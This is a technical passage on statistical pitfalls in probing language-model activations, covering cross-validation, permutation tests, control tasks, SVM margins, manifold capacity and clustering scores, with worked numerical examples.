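Combrisson and Jerbi also trained classifiers on 100 sets of randomly labelled random numbers, using ten-fold cross-validation. With fewer than 100 examples, two-class accuracy sometimes reached 70%. Using five folds, or repeating the procedure 20 times, barely reduced the spread in accuracy, and leaving out one example at a time increased it.

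Accuracy estimates are just as unreliable when the classes really do differ. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Based on these simulations and results from real brain scans, 90% of estimates fall within about ±15 percentage points for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. The binomial formula gives only ±7 for 100 examples because it ignores variation from the choice of training set. Many studies use the spread between folds as their error bar, but the folds share training data, and in the simulations these error bars were at most 70% as wide as they should have been.

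Varoquaux then applied almost 50 standard analysis pipelines to one person's brain scans, after swapping the labels in every second session so that the true accuracy was 50%. With all 12 sessions, the results ranged from 44% to 52%. With four sessions, one pipeline reached 71%. A probe's result also depends on how the analysis is set up. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list the penalty, the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal class sizes and the data split as choices that affect it.

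Prompts are much easier to collect than brain scans, so small samples are harder to excuse here. Bouwens divided 215 prompts among 16 categories, or about 13 per category, so the standard deviation of a single category's accuracy can be as large as 14 percentage points. Even a probe that gets 200 out of 200 right could still have a true error rate of 1.5%.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

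Choosing the layer with the highest held-out accuracy also tends to overstate that accuracy. If 32 layers gave independent results at chance on the same 200 prompts, the highest would average about 57%, or 2.07 standard deviations above 50%. The chance that at least one layer beat the table's 56% threshold would be about 70%. The real excess is smaller because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, which makes their results correlated.

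Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring accuracy on another prevents chance results in the first set from inflating the reported accuracy. Choo and colleagues chose layers using 160 validation requests, then tested them once on 920 others. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* contrasts this procedure with choosing the layer on the test data, which it calls an invalid selection method. Some studies still report the layer that did best on the held-out set. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) does so openly, and presents the result as the strongest signal in the model, not as the performance of a tested selection procedure.

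When data are scarce, nested cross-validation can select the layer along with the penalty. Di Cicco did this over 50 random splits, choosing among eight late layers. Layer 30 was selected in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and the other five layers in the remaining 13. All eight performed almost equally well, so the "best layer" from a single split would have been more or less arbitrary.

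Acharya and colleagues measured the bias from reporting the best layer. Across 12 layers and 800 examples per task, the best layer's accuracy exceeded that of the properly selected layer by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. Twelve independent two-class results at chance would give an excess of about 2.9 points. A bias of this size matters little for a probe with 95% accuracy, but it could fully explain a result of 52%.

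### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the chance level from the data. The researcher shuffles the labels among the prompts, reruns the entire procedure, records the accuracy, and repeats this several hundred times. These accuracies form the shuffled-label baseline. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the real labels do, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies a permutation test to a small study, with 100 prompts in 8,192 dimensions. The researchers used stratified five-fold cross-validation, chose the penalty within each training fold, and repeated the whole procedure on 200 label shuffles per layer. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Combrisson and Jerbi found that permutation tests and the binomial formula gave similar thresholds on noise. They note, however, that the formula's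 p-values can be too small because it assumes independent predictions, and cross-validated predictions are not independent.

Shuffling the task labels can also correct for choosing the best layer after testing them all. The researcher applies each shuffle to every layer, keeps only the highest accuracy, and compares the best real layer's accuracy with these maxima. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* uses the maximum across all tests in this way for brain signals. If every template has one task type, the researcher should shuffle the types among templates. Shuffling them among single prompts gives prompts from the same template different labels, which makes chance results look less variable than they are.

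A permutation test can reject only the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the vectors. Any link between them can lead to rejection, including one through prompt length or punctuation. Sahoo and colleagues concluded that their probes had detected the format of the prompts, even though the probes' perfect held-out accuracy would pass every such test. Cross-validation doesn't rule out this problem either, because a format that marks a task type in the training folds also marks it in the test fold.

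### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also do well because it has memorised the items in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model with two layers that process context, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

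| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random tags, so its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise. It also often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, apparently because of the final "s", a mistake the linear probe made less often. Layer 1 gave higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which would help a probe predict both random and real tags.

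A control task differs from a shuffled-label baseline because each word's random tag stays the same from training to test. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so no probe can predict them on new examples. Some later accounts omit this distinction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task only as random labels for inputs, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) computes selectivity after permuting the target values.

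The distinction matters for task types because each prompt usually occurs only once. If every prompt gets its own random label, held-out accuracy on the control task is at chance by construction, and selectivity is accuracy minus $1/K$. A real control task needs something that recurs, such as a template. The researcher would give each template a random task type and split its prompts between the training and test sets. If the probe does well, it can recognise templates. Keeping each template in one fold prevents the probe from using template recognition to raise held-out accuracy in the main result. Acharya and colleagues used grouped splits of this kind and word-only baselines instead of a random-label control.

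*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task does not resemble language. A word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. The method under study reached 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests showed the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on the control task. A model's vectors may encode which word is present, which makes random tags easy for any probe to learn.

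### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replied that researchers should measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort it needs, in bits. Suppose two people have the same activation vectors, but only one knows the labels and has to send them to the other. Without a probe, sending $n$ labels from $K$ classes takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. With a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits, but the receiver also needs the probe.

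One solution, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's weights. The online code avoids sending weights. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at full price, both people train the same probe on them, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last block:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_j\left(y_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}} \mid x_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}}\right),$$

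where $p_j$ is the probe after training on the first $t_j$ prompts and $S$ is the number of blocks.

For example, suppose there are 200 prompts of two types and the probe is retrained after 25, 50 and 100 prompts. Encoding the first 25 labels takes 25 bits. If the probe then gives the correct label a typical probability of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 in the next three blocks, those blocks take about 8, 8 and 7 bits, for a total of 48. At another layer the probabilities might be 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95, and the total would be 85 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs more examples to predict well.

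Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger nonlinear probe. On ELMo's embedding layer, its accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the vectors suit the random tags better. But the description length, measured with an online code, was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Description length was also more stable. ELMo's layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 in one run (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy in another with a different random starting point (97.38% against 97.48%). Their online codes differed clearly, at 96 and 115 kilobits.

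The online code suits linear probes for task types because it only requires training the same kind of probe repeatedly on growing subsets of the data. With a few hundred prompts, the code's length depends noticeably on which prompts come first, so a researcher should average it over several random orders. The online code does not protect against confounds. If a format cue identifies the task type in every prompt, a probe can easily learn it from a handful of examples, which would produce a very short code.

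## Margins and manifold capacity

If the probes at layers 12 and 25 both reach 100% held-out accuracy, accuracy cannot show at which layer the task types are further apart. Researchers use the margin and manifold capacity to compare such layers. The margin is the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest training point. Manifold capacity reflects how few randomly chosen dimensions are enough to separate the classes. Randomly labelled prompts also have a margin and a capacity, and both values depend on the number of prompts, so neither measure means much without a shuffled-label baseline.

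### The hard-margin support vector machine

When two classes are linearly separable, many hyperplanes separate them. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the largest margin. With labels $y_i = 1$ and $y_i = -1$, the hard-margin version solves

$$\min_{w,\,b} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The quantity $y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)$ is the functional margin of point $i$. It is positive if the point is on the correct side, but doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles it without moving the hyperplane. Dividing it by $\lVert w \rVert$ gives the geometric margin, the point's distance from the hyperplane. At the solution the smallest functional margin is exactly 1, so the nearest point is $1/\lVert w \rVert$ away, and minimizing $\lVert w \rVert$ maximizes this distance. "Margin" sometimes means the full gap between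 the classes, $2/\lVert w \rVert$.

For example, suppose class $A$ lies at 5 and 7 on a number line and class $B$ at 0 and 1. The solution is $w = 0.5$ and $b = -1.5$, which puts the boundary at 3 and gives a margin of $1/0.5 = 2$. Only the points at 5 and 1, called support vectors, determine this solution. In any number of dimensions, the margin is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes.

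A logistic regression probe's score is a functional margin, so larger scores at one layer than at another may only mean that the penalty was weaker or the fitting ran longer there.

### Soft margins and the penalty C

The hard-margin problem has no solution if the classes overlap. The soft-margin version gives each point a shortfall $\xi_i$ and charges for it:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

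The shortfall is 0 for points at or beyond the margin, between 0 and 1 for points on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and above 1 for misclassified points.

If the classes are separable, a large enough $C$ gives the hard-margin solution. Gao and colleagues used this to test for separability by fitting linear SVMs with $C$ set to $10^4$, $10^6$ and $10^8$. They counted a layer as separable if any of the three made no training errors, which was true for 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. The perceptron, an older algorithm that corrects $w$ after each mistake, found a perfect boundary in only 144. Separability doesn't depend on the algorithm, so the perceptron missed an existing boundary in at least some of the other cases. The SVM solver did not always converge either, and Gao and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic, not a proof.

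A small enough $C$ has the same effect as a strong penalty in logistic regression. If the classes are the same size, every training vector counts equally, with weight $C$, and $w$ points along the difference between the class means, a result that *Geometric GAN* (2017) summarises. In that case halving $C$ doubles $1/\lVert w \rVert$ although the data have not changed, so $1/\lVert w \rVert$ is no longer the distance to the nearest point.

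### Vector length grows with depth

If every activation vector at a layer doubled in length, the margin would double too, but no prompt would be easier to classify. Vectors do get longer in later layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that this is expected when every layer adds to the residual stream, and reports rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, length grew by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that length often grows by several orders of magnitude from the embedding to the last layer.

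In Qwen3-8B-Base, a rise in the margin from 5 to 22 could therefore come from longer vectors alone. Using the same $C$ at every layer does not correct for this, because multiplying all vectors by 4.4 has the same effect on the soft-margin boundary as multiplying $C$ by $4.4^2 \approx 19$. The later layer is in effect regularized much less.

### The margin of meaningless labels

Besides the problem of length, a margin can be large even when the labels mean nothing, as an idealised case shows. Suppose we have $n$ prompts, half of each type. Each activation vector is the sum of a class mean, at $+m$ or $-m$ along one axis, and a noise vector of length $R$. The noise vectors are orthogonal to that axis and to each other. Noise vectors with independent random coordinates nearly meet these conditions when $d$ is much larger than $n$.

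To find the margin, take one weighted average of the points in each class. Along the class axis, the two averages are always $2m$ apart. The noise adds $R^2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared distance, and this is smallest when all $n/2$ weights in a class equal $2/n$. The smallest squared distance between the hulls is therefore $4m^2 + 4R^2/n$, and the margin is half its square root:

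$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{m^2 + \frac{R^2}{n}}.$$

With $n = 200$ and $R = 100$, a real difference of $m = 5$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{75} \approx 8.66$. Shuffling the labels puts about as many prompts of each real type into both groups, so $m$ becomes 0. The margin is still $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, so most of the original margin did not come from the task types.

| Prompts | Margin, shuffled labels | Margin, $m = 5$ | Ratio |
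|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.14 | 15.00 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 7.07 | 8.66 | 1.22 |
| 800 | 3.54 | 6.12 | 1.73 |

The margin is largest in the smallest sample, where it is least informative. Unequal class sizes also inflate it. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) gives a formula for the margin as $d$ grows and the sample sizes stay fixed. The formula matches the result above for equal classes, but with 20 prompts of one type and 180 of the other, the margin for $m = 5$ rises from 8.66 to 12.8, and the shuffled margin rises to 11.8. A study that separates each task type from all the others will therefore tend to find larger margins for rare types. A single stray prompt has much less effect. By Nakayama's formulas, adding a prompt midway between the class means to one of the two classes of 100 reduces the margin by only 0.4%.

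New prompts lie $m^2/8.66 \approx 2.9$ from the boundary, compared with 8.66 for training prompts, because their noise is orthogonal to all the training noise and only the class axis affects their score. If the noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation along any one direction is $100/64 \approx 1.6$, and the probe still classifies about 97% of new prompts correctly. A probe can therefore have high held-out accuracy even when its margin is only 22% above the baseline.

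### Normalising the margin

The usual corrections for vector length differ in what they assume.

| Correction | Assumption | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the overall mean, then divide by the typical distance from it | The overall spread is a fair unit of length | A few very large dimensions can determine the spread |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | Length carries no information about the task type | It can create or destroy separability |
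| Standardise each dimension | All dimensions deserve equal weight | It magnifies noise in dimensions that barely vary |
| Divide by the distance between the class means | That distance is mostly real, not sampling noise | It can hide the difference between real and shuffled labels |
| Divide by the shuffled-label margin | Shuffling removes only the link between labels and vectors | Prompts that share a template have to be shuffled together |

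Dimensions with very large values are a practical concern. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found single activation values more than 3,000 times the mean. Standardising each dimension deals with this and gives the vectors the same average squared length, $d$, at every layer. However, the result then depends on the coordinate axes, which have no guaranteed meaning in the residual stream.

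*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) divides distances from the SVM boundary by the distance between the class means. The paper uses a soft margin and more word vectors than dimensions. The same correction would be useless in the orthogonal-noise example, because the class means there are the closest points of the two convex hulls. The margin is therefore exactly half the distance between the means, and the ratio is 0.5 for any labels.

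Dividing by the spread within each class along $w$ fails on training data for a related reason. In the example, every training point lies exactly at the margin, so this spread is zero. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that this effect, called data piling, is possible whenever there are enough dimensions to guarantee separability. The spread therefore has to be measured on held-out prompts.

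The shuffled-label ratio corrects for length and sampling noise. It is the safest choice for comparing layers, as long as every layer uses the same prompts and preprocessing. The ratio still rises with $n$ (see the table of margins), so ratios from studies of different sizes are not comparable.

### Margin profiles across layers

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, used margins from all layers together to tell safe from unsafe prompts. They tested nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters on seven safety benchmarks. For each prompt, they read the activation vector at the last token of every layer and computed three signed values, all positive on the safe side:

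- the distance to the mean of the unsafe prompts minus the distance to the mean of the safe prompts
- the same comparison using the eight nearest neighbours in each class, with distances based on angle
- the score of a logistic regression probe, which is a functional margin

Each prompt thus has three profiles over depth. Sim and Park summarised each profile with 13 numbers and trained a classifier on all 39. Its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.941 for a probe at the best single layer. The most useful numbers described the level of the margins, meaning which side of the boundary a prompt was on and how far from it. They reached 0.954 by themselves. Numbers describing movement towards the unsafe side between layers reached 0.900, and those describing the shape of the profile reached 0.851.

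They also trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. For the three hardest benchmarks, they measured separation as the gap between the classes' mean margins divided by the spread within classes. With the logistic regression probe, separation fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the new one, while with distances to the class means it fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. Part of the probe's drop may come from measuring its training separation on the prompts used to fit it, as in the orthogonal-noise example. But the probe still did better on new prompts from familiar benchmarks, where its margins gave an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.883 for distances to the class means.

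### What manifold capacity measures

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, use "manifold" to mean the set of activation vectors that share a class label. They consider $P$ manifolds in $N$ dimensions and randomly assign each manifold to one of two groups. A hyperplane almost always separates the groups when $P/N$ is below a critical value, called the manifold capacity, and almost never does when $P/N$ is above it. The capacity is highest when every manifold is a single point, where it equals 2, matching Cover's limit of two points per weight. Wider manifolds are harder to separate, so their capacity is lower.

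Chun and colleagues use a version for two manifolds with their real labels. It takes three steps.

1. Multiply each vector by its label, 1 or $-1$. A hyperplane through the origin separates the classes exactly when some $w$ has a positive product with every signed point $y_i x_i$.
2. Form the cone $V$ of all sums of the signed points with nonnegative weights. The cone is narrow if the signed points lie in similar directions.
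3. Draw a vector $g$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, find the point $\Pi_V(g)$ of the cone nearest to it, and square that point's length. The average over many draws is $N^*$:

$$N^* = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Pi_V(g) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{capacity} = \frac{2}{N^*}.$$

$N^*$ is roughly the number of random dimensions at which the classes become separable. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) calls the same quantity the statistical dimension of a cone, which equals the ordinary dimension for a flat subspace. The paper proves that a cone and a randomly oriented subspace almost certainly share a direction if their dimensions add up to clearly more than $d$, and almost certainly share none if the total is clearly less. The vectors $w$ that separate the classes form a cone with statistical dimension $d - N^*$, so a random subspace of $N$ dimensions almost certainly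 contains a separating $w$ once $N$ is clearly above $N^*$.

In the orthogonal-noise example with $m = 0$, the signed points are 200 orthogonal vectors. The cone they form has half the dimension of the space they span, so $N^* = 100$ and the capacity is 0.020 for any choice of labels. With $m = 5$, $N^*$ falls to about 87 and the capacity rises to 0.023.

Meaningless labels give a capacity of about $4/n$. This kind of baseline depends only on the sample size. Mamou and colleagues found that shuffled labels in the language model BERT came close to such a baseline, and *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) reports the same for speech networks.

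Unlike the margin, capacity does not depend on vector length, because multiplying each vector by any positive number leaves the cone unchanged. Growth in vector length with depth therefore does not affect it. Capacity does depend on the choice of origin, because the formula has no offset. If the classes lie at 1 and 3 on a number line, the signed points are on opposite sides of zero, so the cone is the whole line and the capacity is 2. Subtracting the mean makes the signed points coincide, so the cone is half the line and the capacity is 4.

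### Capacity while a model reasons

Chun and colleagues measured capacity while models wrote out their reasoning. One task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated 256 expressions with 31 operations each, solving the operations one at a time in a fixed format, and got every operation right in 98% of the expressions. The researchers read activation vectors at layer 20 at fixed places in the text, such as the colon just before a result, and labelled them by whether one chosen operation came out true or false. The two classes were therefore answers, not task types.

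Manifold capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote its result, then quickly fell to near the random baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation needed that result. Probe accuracy also peaked before the result, but stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations.

The other task tested eligibility. Each of 256 items described an applicant and set four criteria, such as a minimum income. The model had to check each criterion and then combine the results in three "and" or "or" steps. Ministral made no mistakes, and capacity at layer 20 rose and fell in the same way. The pattern also appeared on the logic task in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at layer 26 and gpt-oss-20b at layer 13, although gpt-oss-20b got every operation right in only 66% of the expressions.

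Chun and colleagues tested whether capacity rises the second time only because the model is about to write the earlier result again. They had the model write asterisks in place of the earlier results, and capacity still rose. They conclude that high probe accuracy shows that the model has retained information, whereas high capacity shows that the information is ready for use in the current computation.

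### Does capacity avoid the problems of probe training?

Chun and colleagues argue that capacity avoids the confounds of probe training because it has "no free parameters, no regularization, and no train/test split". This is partly right, since capacity requires no choice of penalty strength or stopping rule and cannot vary with the split. It also distinguishes real labels from shuffled ones when $n \le d$, whereas training accuracy is 100% for both.

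Manifold capacity is computed from the same labeled points it describes, so it has some of the weaknesses of a training score. Its baseline is about $4/n$ for $n$ prompts, or 0.016 for 256 prompts and 0.040 for 100. A capacity of 0.03 would be nearly double the baseline with 256 prompts but below it with 100.

Because capacity is computed without held-out data, near-copies can also inflate it, as with the 200 prompts from 40 templates in the earlier cross-validation example. Suppose the vectors within a template are identical and those of different templates are orthogonal. If each template has a random task type, the cone has only 40 distinct edges, $N^*$ is 20 and the capacity is 0.10. Shuffling the labels among single prompts gives a baseline of about 0.05, so the random task types appear twice as separable as chance. To avoid this, the researcher has to shuffle the labels by whole template.

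Like probe accuracy, capacity can be raised by features that correlate with the label. In the logic task, if each input is independently true half the time, an "and" is true in a quarter of cases and an "or" in three quarters. The operator appears in the text just before the result, where capacity peaks, so part of the peak could reflect the operator. The operator cannot explain the whole peak, because knowing it gives an accuracy of only 67% if "and", "or" and "xor" are equally common, and the probes came close to 100% at that point.

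The later fall in capacity is also weaker evidence about readiness than Chun and colleagues suggest. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* points out that capacity reflects how many randomly chosen neurons a classifier needs, not how well the best classifier with access to all of them would do. The learned weights in a language model's later layers can pick out one particular direction instead of reading random dimensions. In the orthogonal-noise example, capacity is only 15% above its baseline, yet a single direction classifies about 97% of new prompts correctly. A small, consistent difference along one direction would produce this combination of high accuracy and near-baseline capacity, and a later layer with suitable weights could still use that difference.

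## Measures of clustering and how they differ from separability

Probe accuracy, margins and manifold capacity concern boundaries between task types, whereas clustering scores compare distances between points, so the two kinds of measure can disagree. Two classes can be almost perfectly separable and still have a clustering score near zero, and points can form tight clusters whose labels a linear probe cannot predict.

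### Scoring the researcher's labels

The most common clustering score is the silhouette score. For prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other prompts of its own type, and $b_i$ its mean distance to the prompts of the nearest other type. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score for a layer is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 when the types are compact and far apart, about 0 when they overlap, and negative when prompts tend to be closer to another type than to their own.

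Because $b_i$ is measured against the nearest other type, the score depends on which types the study includes. If a researcher adds summarisation prompts that lie close to the translation prompts, the silhouette for translation falls, even though translation is as far from arithmetic as before. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) avoids this by scoring one pair of groups at a time.

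Two older indices use the class means $\mu_k$. The Davies-Bouldin index compares each class with the one it is most easily confused with:

$$DB = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{j \ne k} \frac{S_k + S_j}{\lVert \mu_k - \mu_j \rVert},$$

where $S_k$ is the average distance of the points in class $k$ from their mean. Low values are good. For two classes, a value below 1 means that the distance between the means exceeds the two spreads added together. Some studies report only the distance between the means divided by the spread. When both classes have the same spread, the Davies-Bouldin index is 2 divided by that ratio.

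The Calinski-Harabasz index divides the variation between classes by the variation within them. With $n_k$ points in class $k$ and overall mean $\mu$,

$$CH = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2 / (K-1)}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 / (n-K)}.$$

The index is about 1 when the labels are meaningless, and it grows with the number of prompts when the groups really differ. Researchers can therefore use it to compare layers within one study, but not to compare studies of different sizes.

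Fisher's ratio is usually computed along a single line. If the projections of two classes onto the line have means $m_A$ and $m_B$ and variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, the ratio is

$$F = \frac{(m_A - m_B)^2}{v_A + v_B}.$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the discriminability index $d'$, which equals $\sqrt{2F}$ where $F$ is Fisher's ratio, along the difference of means or a probe's direction. For normal distributions with equal variances, a cut halfway between the means classifies a share $\Phi(d'/2)$ of new points correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fisher's ratio is therefore directly linked to linear separability, unlike the scores above. The direction has to come from different prompts than those scored, because data piling can make the ratio infinite on the training prompts.

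A variant in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) sums the squared differences between the means over all dimensions in its numerator but averages the variances in its denominator. With 200 prompts, 1,000 independent dimensions and randomly assigned labels, this ratio is about 10, so it can't be interpreted without a shuffled-label baseline. The paper also reports class overlap, the share of points closer to the mean of the wrong class, which is the error rate of the difference-of-means classifier.

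Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced the generalized discrimination value (GDV) to compare the layers of a network. They standardise each dimension, halve it, and compute

$$GDV = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left( \bar{d}_{\text{within}} - \bar{d}_{\text{between}} \right),$$

where the first term averages the mean distance within each class and the second averages the mean distance between each pair of classes. The value is about 0 for shuffled labels and $-1$ for two equal classes that have each shrunk to a point. In their two-dimensional test, two normal distributions centred on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gave $-0.72$ with a standard deviation of 0.2 and $-0.14$ with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier would be right 99.98% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second.

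### Two classes in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose two equally common classes are spherical normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension and means 6 apart along one axis. The best boundary lies three standard deviations from each mean and classifies 99.9% of points correctly. A difference-of-means classifier trained on only 100 prompts from each class would classify about 99% of new prompts correctly.

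The distances look very different. Each dimension adds 2 to the expected squared distance between two points of the same class, for a total of 2,000. For two points of different classes the total is 2,036. The typical distances are therefore $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$ and $\sqrt{2036} \approx 45.1$, and the silhouette is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2000}{2036}} \approx 0.009.$$

The classifier can ignore the 999 dimensions in which the classes do not differ, but a distance adds up all of them.

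The general pattern depends on $f$, the share of the total variance that lies between the classes. Here the class axis contributes 9 units of variance between classes, and all dimensions together contribute 1,000 within them, so $f = 9/1009 \approx 0.009$. For two equally common classes of this shape in many dimensions,

$$\text{silhouette} \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{1+f}}, \qquad DB \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad GDV \approx -\frac{f}{\sqrt{2}} \ \text{ for small } f,$$

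where the GDV uses the value of $f$ after standardisation. All three thus measure how much of the variation between prompts is due to the label. A linear probe needs only one direction in which the label stands out from the noise, and that direction may account for a tiny share of the total.

Schilling and colleagues describe the GDV as independent of the number of dimensions, and so suitable for comparing layers of different widths. They tested this by adding copies of existing coordinates, which leaves the value unchanged. But adding dimensions of unrelated noise moves it towards zero. In the 1,000-dimension example it is $-0.0006$, compared with $-0.14$ for their heavily overlapping classes.

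### Tight clusters that a linear probe cannot label

In the reverse case, four tight clusters of equal size sit on the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label (the XOR pattern). A clustering method set to find four groups recovers them without error. But the points with each label have the same mean, so a logistic regression probe stays at chance. A line that cuts off one corner would classify 75% of the points correctly, but fitting a logistic regression does not produce that line.

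The table compares the two examples. It gives values for large samples, and the Calinski-Harabasz index assumes 2,000 prompts.

| Measure | Good values | 1,000-dimension example | Four clusters, XOR labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, new prompts | 100% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Fisher's ratio, best line | high | 18 | 0 |
| Silhouette | near 1 | 0.009 | 0.29 |
| GDV | near −1 | −0.0006 | −0.21 |
| Davies-Bouldin | near 0 | 10.5 | infinite |
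| Calinski-Harabasz | high | 19 | 0 |
| Distance between means / spread | high | 0.19 | 0 |

The silhouette and the GDV both rank the XOR labels as far better clustered than the separable classes. On a square with sides of length 1, a point's mean distance to its own class is $(0 + \sqrt{2})/2 \approx 0.71$, because half of that class is on the same corner and half is on the opposite one. Its distance to every point of the other class is 1. The indices based on class means give XOR the worst possible value, since the two means coincide. A linear probe can therefore fail on classes with a silhouette of 0.29 and succeed on classes with a silhouette of 0.009.

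### Dimensions that dominate the distances

Activation vectors are also not spread evenly in all directions, which is a problem for clustering measures. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in every language model it tested, between one and five dimensions often dominated both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares vectors by angle. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not influence the models' behaviour to a matching degree, and they correlated strongly with token position and punctuation.

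Adding one such dimension to the 1,000-dimension example, with a standard deviation of 100 and no relation to the classes, lowers the silhouette from 0.009 to below 0.002. The best linear classifier gives the new dimension no weight and is still right 99.9% of the time. The silhouette can also be high for a reason unrelated to the task. For example, if arithmetic prompts are shorter than translation prompts, a large dimension that tracks position may differ between them and produce a high silhouette.

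Standardising each dimension solves this problem, but switching from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity does not. A silhouette score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the distance measure and the preprocessing.

### Finding clusters without the labels

All the scores so far use the researcher's labels. A clustering algorithm instead groups the vectors without the labels, and the researcher checks whether the groups match the task types. This is a harder test, because the task types have to be among the most prominent differences between the prompts.

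K-means starts from $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their assigned centres. K-means assigns every point to a cluster, and the researcher has to choose $k$. Density methods such as HDBSCAN define clusters as crowded regions separated by sparse ones, and can leave points unassigned.

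The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares the resulting clusters with the labels. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of prompts on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both prompts together or by keeping them apart. Since random groupings also agree on many pairs, the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$ARI = \frac{RI - \mathbb{E}[RI]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[RI]}.$$

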